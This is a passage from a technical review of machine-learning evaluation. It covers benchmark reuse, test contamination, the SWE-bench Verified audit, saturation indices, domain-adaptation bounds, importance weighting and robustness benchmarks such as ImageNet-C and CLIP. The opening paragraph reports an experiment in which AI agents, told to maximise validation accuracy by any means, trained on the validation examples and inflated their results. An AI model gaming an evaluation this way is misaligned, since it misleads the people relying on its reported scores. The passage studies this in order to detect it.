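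Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit. They let the agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. Some agents trained on those examples directly. At 38 of 102 points in these runs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one, and a reproducer with a 128-token prompt failed to match the validation result at all 38. It also failed at 6 of the other 64 points.

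So a failure to reproduce a result from a short prompt may be a useful warning sign, but this was an easy case because training on the answers is much cruder than making small, well-meant choices over years. The reassuring results also depended on a neutral instruction to "try a range of approaches" and on software that blocked the agents' access to the validation files.

### When the test items are in the training data

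The bounds for adaptive reuse assume a model can depend on the test items only through earlier scores, but a language model trained on web text may have seen the items themselves. The one-bit leaderboard in Bertran and colleagues' experiments could reveal at most about 24 bits over 50 submissions with seven improvements. By comparison, the answer key to 1,000 four-option questions is 2,000 bits, and one web page can contain all of it. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their agents might have memorised public validation data in pretraining, though the agents' gradual improvement suggests the agents did not rely on it.

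Contamination can inflate a score the first time anyone runs the test. If a model can answer 60% of questions like those on the test without having seen them, and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the items, it will score 68%. A model may also have seen an item without memorising it, so finding a test item in the training data does not show how much the score rose.

One way to measure the effect is to test models on new questions of the same kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues introduced GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 word problems written to match the popular public benchmark GSM8K. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to drop more,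 which suggests memorisation. But as with the new ImageNet images, part of a drop may come from a difference in difficulty.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes a subtler problem that new questions do not reveal. A developer who knows that a benchmark consists of multiple-choice exam questions can train a model on thousands of other such questions. The model then does better on fresh questions too, so its source error on that task has really fallen and there is no test-reuse gap. But comparing it with a model trained on fewer of them gives little evidence about which would be better at anything else.

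To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors fine-tuned all the models on the same task-specific data before testing them. On both GSM8K and the exam benchmark MMLU, newer models had outperformed older ones trained with similar amounts of computing power, but this advantage largely disappeared after the fine-tuning. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but it measures how models perform after fine-tuning that the versions people use haven't had.

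### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the change is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests were faulty.

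The auditors examined 138 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The share is probably lower among the remaining tasks, where models struggled less.

Faulty tests lower the score of a model that writes correct code, while contamination raises the score of one that has memorised the published fix. Both faults can also affect the same task. If a test accepts only code that matches details missing from the task description, a model that has memorised the original solution is more likely to pass than one that works out its own. A higher score at the top of the ranking may then reflect better recall. Epoch AI (2026) rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

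### Saturation is a different problem

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, reports that private test sets gave no protection against saturation. It defines saturation as the point where the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level the benchmark allows. Private test sets should still help against contamination, since developers can't train on items they have never seen.

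Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

SE is a standard error for the difference between the two scores, except that it uses √n in place of the number of test items n. Akhtar and colleagues made this change so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate the results. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

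Changing the standard error can greatly change the index. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items and the top scores range from 90% to 88%. The index is 0.81, which is high. With the ordinary standard error, it would be practically zero, because 10,000 items are enough to detect a two-point difference. Akhtar and colleagues found that both versions ranked the benchmarks similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five categories.

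The formula also has no term for how close the scores are to the ceiling. Five models between 30% and 31% on the same benchmark would get an index of 0.98, though the task is far from solved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and say that it is often hard to separate from saturation in practice.

The study included only 8 private test sets and 52 public ones. A saturation rate measured on eight benchmarks has a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, so the study would probably not detect a difference even if private benchmarks saturated half as often as public ones. Saturation was more common among older benchmarks, rising from 43% of those less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant.

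A larger sample still wouldn't settle whether private test sets prevent overfitting, because saturation doesn't measure overfitting. If five models truly answer 99% of all such questions correctly, the benchmark is saturated even though every score is accurate, and keeping the questions private wouldn't prevent that. Overfitting can also make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose five models all have a true accuracy of 80% on a benchmark with 10,000 items, but one has memorised enough answers to score 95%. The memorised answers lower the saturation index from close to 1 to almost zero, so the benchmark appears to separate the best models well.

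## How deployment error depends on the difference between training and deployment data

A fresh test set from the source distribution removes the test-reuse gap but does not measure the shift gap. Suppose a pedestrian detector is trained on pictures that are 90% daytime and 10% night, and a delivery firm then uses it where 10% are daytime and 90% are night. The detector gets 2% of day pictures and 20% of night pictures wrong. Its source error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, and its deployment error is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%. The shift gap is 14.4 percentage points, even though the detector's error rate on each kind of picture has not changed.

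Anyone who knows both error rates and both proportions can work this out. But developers usually have only labelled source data and, at best, unlabelled inputs from deployment. How much they can conclude depends on what they assume.

### A bound on the shift gap

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard bound for yes-or-no classification. For every model h in a class H,

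deployment error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

D measures how far the two input distributions differ, based on how often models in H disagree with each other. Any two of these models disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and D is the largest difference between those fractions over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and deployment error that a single model in H can reach.

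The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the model that attains λ.

- When h is wrong about a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. The deployment error of h is therefore at most the deployment error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs.
- By the definition of D, that rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement on source inputs.
- On a source input, h and h* can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at most as often as their two source errors combined.

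Adding these up gives the source error of h, D, and the two errors of h*, which make up λ.

Estimating D requires no labels. A developer can train a classifier to tell source inputs from deployment inputs, and the more accurate the classifier, the further apart the distributions are. In the example, a classifier that answers "deployment" for every night picture is wrong about 10% of the source pictures and 10% of the deployment pictures, which gives an estimate of 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. D is also 0.8 if H contains two models that agree on all day pictures and disagree on all night pictures.

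The bound on the detector's deployment error is then at least 3.8% + 80%, or 83.8%, but the actual error is 18.2%. The bound is this loose because D is based on the worst pair of models in the class. The actual gap between 3.8% and 18.2% is 0.8 times the 18-point difference between the detector's night and day errors, while the bound uses 100 points instead of 18.

The bound is even worse for large networks. If a class of models can produce every labelling of the sampled pictures, it contains two models that agree on all the source pictures and disagree on all the target pictures. The measured D is then 1, so the bound is vacuous, as the capacity bounds were.

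Ben-David and colleagues did not use the bound as a numerical guarantee either. They trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. Product types with a larger estimated distance from clothing gave higher errors, so the estimate was useful for ranking sources. But for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was above one half, so the bound could not guarantee a lower error than a coin toss. The theorem also adds a term for sampling error in D, which they left out of their calculations. With their 1,601-dimensional class and at most 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type, this term would be about 9.

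The remaining term, λ, includes the deployment error of h*, which nobody can measure without labels from deployment. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough of these labels to measure it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. For the reviews, they assumed that λ was negligible, because a classifier that recognises positive and negative words should work for any product. That assumption is reasonable, but it is based on knowledge of English rather than on the data.

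Labelled target examples soon become more useful than any amount of source data, because more source examples reduce the sampling error but not the error due to the shift. Ben-David and colleagues also studied training on a weighted mix of source and target data. For values close to those in the review experiments (a VC dimension of 1,601 and a total divergence of 0.715), the mix that minimises their bound gives the source data no weight once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples.

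### Why unlabelled data are not enough

A small D and a small λ together are enough for learning to succeed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that methods that see only labelled source data and unlabelled target data cannot do without either condition. Covariate shift, the assumption that P(y | x) stays the same, cannot replace either one.

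Their construction for λ is like a finely divided ruler. The source inputs are the odd-numbered marks, all labelled 0, and the target inputs are the even-numbered marks, labelled either all 0 or all 1. The models are thresholds, which output 1 below some point on the ruler and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree only on the stretch between them, and any stretch contains nearly the same fraction of the odd marks as of the even marks, so D is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both distributions and so no input's label differs between them.

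A learner receives the same data whether the target labels are all 0 or all 1. If its answers are right for 70% of target inputs in one case, they are right for 30% in the other. Therefore, however much data it has, its error is at least 50% in at least one case.

No real task alternates its labels like this, but the theorem matters because the usual assumptions allow such a task. A guarantee therefore needs a further assumption, such as that similar inputs tend to have the same label. The covariate shift assumption is also hard to check in practice. The same photograph or sentence rarely appears in both training and deployment data, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with the assumption. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* reaches a similar conclusion under stronger assumptions: without strong prior knowledge about the task, guarantees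 under covariate shift need prohibitively large samples.

### Reweighting the source data

If a developer does accept covariate shift, and the source data include every kind of input that deployment will bring, importance weighting gives an exact correction. Write p(x) and q(x) for the probabilities of input x under P and Q, and ℓ(x) for the model's expected loss on x. Then

deployment error = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × ℓ(x)

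The right-hand side is an average over the source distribution, with each example weighted by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The covariate shift assumption is necessary because it makes ℓ(x) the same under both distributions.

For the detector, day pictures have a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and night pictures a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The weighted source error is 0.9 × (1/9) × 2% + 0.1 × 9 × 20% = 18.2%, which equals the deployment error. This weighting works as long as night pictures in deployment resemble those in the source data.

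Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead. In the earlier flu example, flu cases fall from half of all patients to one in twenty, so flu cases get a weight of 0.1 and colds get a weight of 1.9. Applying these weights to January's errors gives July's error rate of 19.25%.

The correction makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate it. The effective sample size, n divided by the average squared weight, is a common measure of this loss of precision. The average squared weight is 0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 9² = 8.11, so 1,000 source pictures have an effective sample size of about 123. The same factor appears in Ben-David and colleagues' version of Hoeffding's inequality for weighted samples. With 900 day and 100 night pictures, the standard error of the estimated deployment error is about 3.6 points, compared with 1.2 points for 1,000 pictures taken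 in deployment. If only 1% of the source pictures showed night and 99% of the deployment pictures did, the effective sample size of 1,000 source pictures would be about ten.

The method fails if there are no night pictures at all. The weight for night would be 0.9/0, and there are no examples to apply it to. Rescaling the remaining weights to average 1 gives an estimate of 2%, and nothing in the calculation shows that the true figure is 18.2%.

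Developers also use the weights in training, to make a model concentrate on the inputs it will meet. Whether this helps depends on whether covariate shift holds, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show with another threshold example. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. A threshold classifier predicts 1 below its cut-off and 0 above it, so the best cut-off for the source data is 0.7, which gets only the top tenth of inputs wrong. If all target inputs lie in that top tenth and keep their source label of 1, ordinary training gets every one wrong, while reweighted training moves the cut-off to 1 and gets them all right. If their labels have changed to 0 in deployment, the results are reversed. The developer sees the same data in both cases, so cannot tell from it which method will work.

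### Why weights fade in networks that fit everything

In the threshold example, weighting changes the model because no threshold can fit all the source data, so the weights determine which mistakes the model makes. An overparameterised network can fit all its training data, and its weighted training error is then zero whatever the weights.

The usual classification loss never reaches zero, so weights can still affect which exact fit training finds, but this effect also fades as training continues. For a correctly classified example, the loss is roughly e^(−s), where s is the gap between the right answer's score and the next highest score. Night pictures in the example weigh 81 times as much as day pictures, and multiplying a loss of e^(−s) by 81 is the same as lowering s by ln 81, or about 4.4. If training continues after the network has fitted every example, s keeps growing, so a difference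 of 4.4 that was large when s was around 5 becomes negligible when s is in the hundreds.

Theorists had proved that gradient descent for linear classifiers on separable data approaches the boundary with the largest margin, which depends on where the training points lie and not on their weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary nonlinear networks behave similarly. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with weights that favoured one class by as much as 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the weights had no clear effect on that number. Fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases gave the same result for most weights.

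Byrd and Lipton also checked whether the differently weighted networks classified images the same way. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed about a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. The first figure is slightly inflated because each weighting's answer was a majority vote over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness. Even so, changing the weighting did not seem to affect the answers more than changing the seed.

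An L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, restored some of the effect of the importance weights. This fits the explanation above, since the penalty stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, also interacted with the importance weights, but Byrd and Lipton could not say exactly how. They found the role of the L2 penalty unsatisfactory. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is meant to determine how much each example counts, but in practice its influence depends on a penalty that developers choose for other reasons.

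*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* later explained these observations formally, using the implicit bias of gradient descent and margins. They don't affect weighting for evaluation, where the model is fixed and the weights are only used to average its errors. The explanation applies only to models that fit their training data. A language model in single-pass pretraining doesn't, so example weights should still influence it. Group-robust training, which gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss, can have the same problem as importance weighting.

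### Extra parameters under covariate shift

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues can loosen as the class of models gets richer, because enlarging the class never reduces D. This suggests that richer classes are riskier under shift, but a looser upper bound does not imply a higher error, and exact calculations for simple models are more favourable to richer classes.

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, start with ordinary linear regression, with more examples than input dimensions and noise of variance σ² in the training labels. For d dimensions and n examples, the expected error on the target distribution is

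σ² × d/(n − d − 1) × average of (target variance / source variance)

where the average runs over the principal directions of the source inputs. The factor before the average is the cost of label noise from the earlier formula, about 1 for 500 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

A shift raises the error when it moves variance towards directions in which the training inputs barely varied, because the data determined the model's weights poorly there. Suppose that source inputs have variance 1.9 along half of the directions and 0.1 along the other half. Without a shift, the average ratio of deployment variance to source variance is 1. If deployment swaps the two halves, the average becomes (0.1/1.9 + 1.9/0.1)/2, or about 9.5, and so does the error in multiples of σ². If deployment inputs instead have variance 2 along the strong directions and none along the weak ones, the average is about 0.53, and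 the model does better in deployment than on the source distribution. The total variance of the inputs is the same in all three cases.

Tripuraneni and colleagues then study random features, treated as a hidden layer that training leaves unchanged. They calculate the exact error in the limit where the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units grow in fixed proportion. A shift that is harder in the sense above gives a higher test error. In the overparameterised range, adding hidden units never increases the error under shift, its bias or its variance. They also derive an exact linear relation between errors on the source and target distributions.

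These conclusions require Gaussian inputs, the same total variance before and after the shift, and a true relation that is linear with coefficients spread at random over all directions. The ordering of shifts is also partial, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The most important restriction may be that the features are random, whereas a trained network learns its features and may learn ones that stop working in deployment.

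A calculation for the minimum-norm fit shows how the extra parameters can help. In the earlier example of benign overfitting, with 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak directions, the noise stored in those directions added about 0.01σ² to the error on source data. With m weak directions, and a shift that multiplies the variance along each of them by c, this part of the error is approximately

σ² × c × 1,000/m

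If deployment inputs vary ten times as widely along the weak directions, c is 100 and the added error rises from 0.01σ² to 1σ², so overfitting that was harmless on the source distribution becomes harmful. If they vary half as widely, c is 1/4 and the added error falls to 0.0025σ², so the shift is beneficial. With a million weak directions instead of 100,000, the added error under the harmful shift would be only 0.1σ², because the model spreads the noise more thinly across them.

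So extra capacity can reduce the damage from a shift even when the shift has made overfitting harmful. However, the formula covers only the error from label noise and assumes that the labels don't depend on the weak directions. If they do, the model has probably failed to learn most of that dependence, and a shift towards those directions increases the resulting error.

### More data under concept shift

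When the relation between inputs and labels changes, fitting the training distribution more closely can increase deployment error. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, analyse this in ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), where the true weight vector changes from β in training to β′ in deployment. They vary the amount of data, not the size of the model, and choose the best penalty for the training distribution, which rules out double descent as an explanation.

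Their main result follows from comparing no data with unlimited data. With no data, the penalty keeps every weight at zero, so when the inputs have equal variance in all directions the expected squared error in deployment is |β′|². With unlimited data, the model learns β exactly and its error is |β − β′|². Let κ be the length of β′ divided by that of β, and θ the angle between them. Dividing both errors by |β|² gives κ² and 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ², so data help only if

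κ cos θ > 1/2

Suppose every effect in deployment is 80% as strong as in training. The error then falls from 0.64 to 0.04 as training data accumulate. If the effects are only 40% as strong, the error rises from 0.16 to 0.36, so a model that learned nothing would do better. If the effects keep their overall strength but change direction, training data become harmful when the angle between the two directions exceeds 60 degrees.

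Nguyen and colleagues show that between the two extremes the error either steadily rises or steadily falls, at least in the limit of many dimensions and many examples. Label noise affects how fast the error changes but not whether it rises or falls. When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the error can reverse direction, because a model learns the high-variance features first. If only the effects of the low-variance features differ between training and deployment, more data first reduce the error and then increase it. If the effects of the high-variance features differ, the error can rise before it falls.

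The same pattern appeared in small Transformers that learn a linear relation from examples in the prompt. If the final question followed a sufficiently different relation, longer prompts led to worse answers. In tests of classifiers for images of handwritten digits and clothing, the low-variance features were shuffled between test images so that they no longer carried information about the label. When few features remained reliable, training on more images lowered accuracy.

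In the Ben-David bound, λ is large in such cases because no single model does well on both distributions. The results for random features exclude these cases by assuming that the true relation between inputs and outputs stays fixed, so they can be much more encouraging.

### Variables the model does not record

Importance weighting requires covariate shift to hold given the variables that determine the weights. For text, those variables are usually a numerical representation of the document, which may omit something that changes in deployment. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, from information that a human reader could find in the text but that the representation omits.

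Omitting a variable such as rain from the weighting can make the estimate of the pedestrian detector's deployment error much too low. Suppose that 10% of the night pictures in the source data show rain, and that the detector's error at night is 16% in dry weather and 56% in rain, so that the average is still 20%. If 30% of night pictures in deployment show rain, the error at night rises to 28% and the deployment error is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 28% = 25.4%. A developer who weights only by day and night still estimates 18.2%, which is 7.2 points too low.

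Lin and colleagues adapt a result from causal statistics to limit this bias:

|bias| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The data determine the last two factors. σ is the typical error in predicting the model's loss from the recorded variables, and ν² is the average squared weight, which is 8.11 for the detector. The other three factors describe the omitted variables. C_Y measures how much of the remaining variation in the loss these variables would explain, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely those two effects are correlated.

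For the detector, σ is about 0.18, ν is 2.85, C_Y is 0.21 and C_D is 0.67. Rain is the only omitted variable and drives both effects, so ρ is 1. The product is 0.072, exactly the bias of 7.2 points. But someone without the facts about rain would have to assume values for ρ, C_Y and C_D, and the bound is only as good as those assumptions. Lin and colleagues suggest calibrating the assumptions by hiding a known variable and measuring how much the results change. The method still requires overlap, which means that everything found in deployment has some chance of appearing in the source data.

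A test of the bound used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, with competition problems from the MATH benchmark as source data and altered versions of those problems as target data. Some alterations were superficial, such as new numbers, while others changed the reasoning required. In both cases, the standard correction overestimated how well the model would do on the altered problems, and the error was larger when the reasoning had changed.

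For the harder alterations, most of the simpler text representations that Lin and colleagues tried gave a ν² close to 1, the value for two identical distributions, so they did not capture the change that made the problems difficult. GPT-4.1's own representation gave a much larger value. One word-list method gave a large negative estimate, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues read it as a possible sign that overlap fails badly.

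Lin and colleagues adjusted the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the bound matched the true scores on the altered problems. This measures how much a representation misses once target labels are available, but it doesn't show that the bound would have predicted the scores in advance.

They also trained small models to minimise the worst-case error directly. On a dataset of emotional tone and another of hate speech, this improved results on the target data compared with the standard correction, but performance declined when the assumed value of ρ × C_Y × C_D was too high. The best value was about 0.8 for emotional tone and 0.06 for hate speech.

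## What robustness benchmarks show about accuracy under shift

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues allows a model with 90% accuracy on source data to have almost any accuracy in deployment. To get a more precise estimate, researchers collect labelled data from a shifted distribution and test many models on it. On many shifts, source accuracy closely predicts accuracy under shift, though the theory does not require this. Among models with the same source accuracy, size seems to matter little.

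### How the benchmarks build a shift

The simplest way to test accuracy under shift is to corrupt existing test images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion to ImageNet photographs. Each type has five levels of severity, making 75 altered versions of the test set. Adding fog to a photograph of a dog changes the image but not the correct label, so this is covariate shift. Networks should not train on these corruptions, because the corrupted images would then no longer be out-of-distribution.

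Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image network. For each corruption, they add up the model's error rates at the five severities, divide by AlexNet's total and multiply by 100. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 76.7, so it made roughly 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it made 45% fewer, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%.

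A network can have a lower mCE than another even if corruption adds just as much to its error rate. Suppose AlexNet's error averages 80% under some kind of blur and ResNet-50's averages 60%. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 75, but the blur has added about 36 points to each network's error rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative score from these increases and found negligible progress on it between AlexNet and ResNet, so nearly all the improvement on corrupted images had come from better performance on clean ones.

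ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, consists of new photographs that people took of household objects in their homes, using assigned angles and backgrounds. A chair might lie on its side in a bedroom, for example, whereas photographs on the web tend to show objects upright and in their usual place. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and networks trained on ImageNet do much worse on it. A later critic found possible labelling errors, but a substantial drop in accuracy remained after he allowed for them.

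Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled shifts that arise in real applications. Three of the datasets illustrate changes of hospital, place and time:

- Camelyon17 asks whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that contributed no training data and that stains and scans its slides differently.
- iWildCam asks which animal, if any, appears in a photograph from an automatic camera. The shifted photographs come from cameras at other locations, with other angles, lighting and backgrounds.
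- FMoW asks what a satellite image shows. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted ones from 2016 to 2018, and the score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst.

More recent benchmarks use image generators to control the strength of a realistic shift. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with gradually more snow, fog or dust, or in an increasingly strong cartoon or painting style. Averaged over 14 such shifts, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91% on unshifted generated images to 72% at the strongest setting. The accuracy of a large version of DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled images, fell only from 92% to 86%. The ranking of models depended on the kind of shift and also changed with its strength, which an average over severities would hide. For example, a plain vision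 transformer was more accurate than competing models on mildly painterly images but less accurate on strongly painterly ones.

Common corruptions still affect models trained on very large datasets. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv2 and CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text, on images altered in nine everyday ways, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes. Frosted-glass blur reduced the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. This figure can't be compared with the older mCE scores because Liu and colleagues chose their own range of severities.

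### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined in *Accuracy on the Line* how much accuracy under shift improves as accuracy on source data improves. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line when both axes used the probit scale.

The probit of an accuracy p is the number z for which a standard Gaussian variable falls below z with probability p. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% about 1, and 97.7% about 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where going from 98% to 99% removes half of the remaining errors. On an ordinary percentage scale, any straight line with a positive slope would eventually pass 100%, the highest possible accuracy.

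Suppose the line for some shift has slope 1 and intercept −0.5. To predict a model's accuracy under shift, take the probit of its source accuracy, subtract 0.5 and convert back:

| Source accuracy | Probit | Probit under shift | Predicted accuracy under shift | Shift gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.02 | 51% | 19 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 63% | 17 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78% | 12 |
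| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87% | 8 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.83 | 97% | 2 |

The gap between source accuracy and accuracy under shift shrinks from 19 points to 2 along a single line. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that a method makes models robust, because any gain in source accuracy along this line would shrink the gap.

The linear fits were often very close. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in probit accuracy (R² = 0.997). The R² for satellite images was 0.984. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern deep networks. The fit was looser for the wildlife cameras, with an R² of 0.88 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and only 0.54 for networks trained from scratch.

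Miller and colleagues also varied one setting at a time. Larger models, longer training, different regularisation and training sets of between 1% and 80% of the full size all moved models along the line relating source accuracy to accuracy under shift. An overparameterised network therefore gains accuracy under these shifts to the extent that it gains accuracy on the source distribution. The divergence bound can't express this pattern because it makes deployment accuracy predictable only when the two accuracies are nearly equal. Here they differ widely, and one still predicts the other.

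### Why a line could arise

Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which the linear relationship can be proved. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is Gaussian with mean yμ and variance σ² in each of d directions. A linear classifier with weight vector θ predicts the sign of θ·x. For an example labelled +1, θ·x has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ|θ|, so the probit of the classifier's accuracy is θ·μ / (σ|θ|), the signal-to-noise ratio of its output.

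The shift multiplies the signal μ by α, multiplies the noise σ by γ, and adds βΔ to the signal, where Δ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. Substituting these changes gives

probit under shift = (α/γ) × source probit + β θ·Δ / (γσ|θ|)

The last term is tiny when d is large, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ. All linear classifiers therefore lie close to one line with slope α/γ, regardless of how they were trained. If the signal is 30% weaker and the noise is unchanged, a classifier with 90% source accuracy gets about 82% under shift, and one with 99% gets about 95%.

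The argument requires that θ doesn't depend on Δ. Pretraining on other data can break this condition, because those data may contain information about the direction of the shift. An adversary who knows the models and chooses the shift to hurt them can break it too.

The theorem explains only some of the experimental results. It covers only linear classifiers, although nearest neighbours and random forests followed the same trend in simulations. The line it predicts always passes close to the point where both accuracies are 50%, so it doesn't produce an intercept such as −0.5. Miller and colleagues present the theorem as a starting point for theory rather than a description of photographs.

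### Effective robustness

The line provides a baseline for judging methods that are supposed to make models robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already proposed such a baseline. If β(x) is the accuracy under shift that ordinary models with source accuracy x achieve, then

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(source accuracy)

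According to the line in the table, a model with 90% source accuracy should reach 78% under shift. If it reaches 85%, it has about 7 points of effective robustness.

Effective robustness can reverse the ranking that raw accuracy gives. Taori and colleagues compare a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on shifted data. But the line above predicts only 63% for the first, so it has about 12 points of effective robustness, while the second is about 2 points below its prediction.

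Effective robustness alone does not make a method useful, because a method can raise it by lowering source accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a method causes. For example, networks trained on images altered to fool them had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that scores each model on its worst answer among neighbouring video frames. But for ResNet-50, this training lowered accuracy under shift by an average of 8.5 points.

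Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models on natural shifts, which use unmodified images, and on synthetic shifts such as the ImageNet-C corruptions. Methods that helped against synthetic shifts rarely helped against natural ones. ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on ObjectNet, a natural shift, with an R² of 0.95, and most methods designed for robustness produced models about as accurate on ObjectNet as their ImageNet accuracy predicted.

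Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but the gains were small and unreliable. A network trained on 11,000 image classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. One network trained on a Google collection of 300 million images gained 1.1 points, but another trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.2 points, so more images alone evidently did not guarantee a gain.

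### CLIP and the role of training data

CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021, moved much further from the line. It learned to match 400 million images with their accompanying text. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each class. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task. The best CLIP model and a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet both scored about 76% on ImageNet, but CLIP scored about 72% on ObjectNet and the ResNet about 33%.

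CLIP differed from earlier networks in the amount and variety of its training data, its use of text and its training objective. Fang and colleagues (2022) separated these factors by training models that differed in one respect at a time. They concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other factors contributed little or nothing. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) likewise summarise this research as showing that most changes to a model or its training do not affect such trends, while more diverse data improve robustness.

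One possible reason for CLIP's robustness is that its huge web-based training set already contains images like those in the shifted test sets. Sketches are out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, but they are common in a web crawl. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2024) tested this explanation by removing training images until the rest were no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's training images are, then retraining CLIP. Accuracy dropped on some test sets but stayed high overall, so close matches alone could not explain the robustness.

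Their *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, from the same year, reached a less favourable conclusion with a stricter filter. They separated natural photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, and trained models on one kind at a time. A significant part of CLIP's performance depended on seeing examples in the style of the test images during training. The two results are compatible, because CLIP can benefit greatly from training on the same broad kind of image without needing near-copies of the test images.

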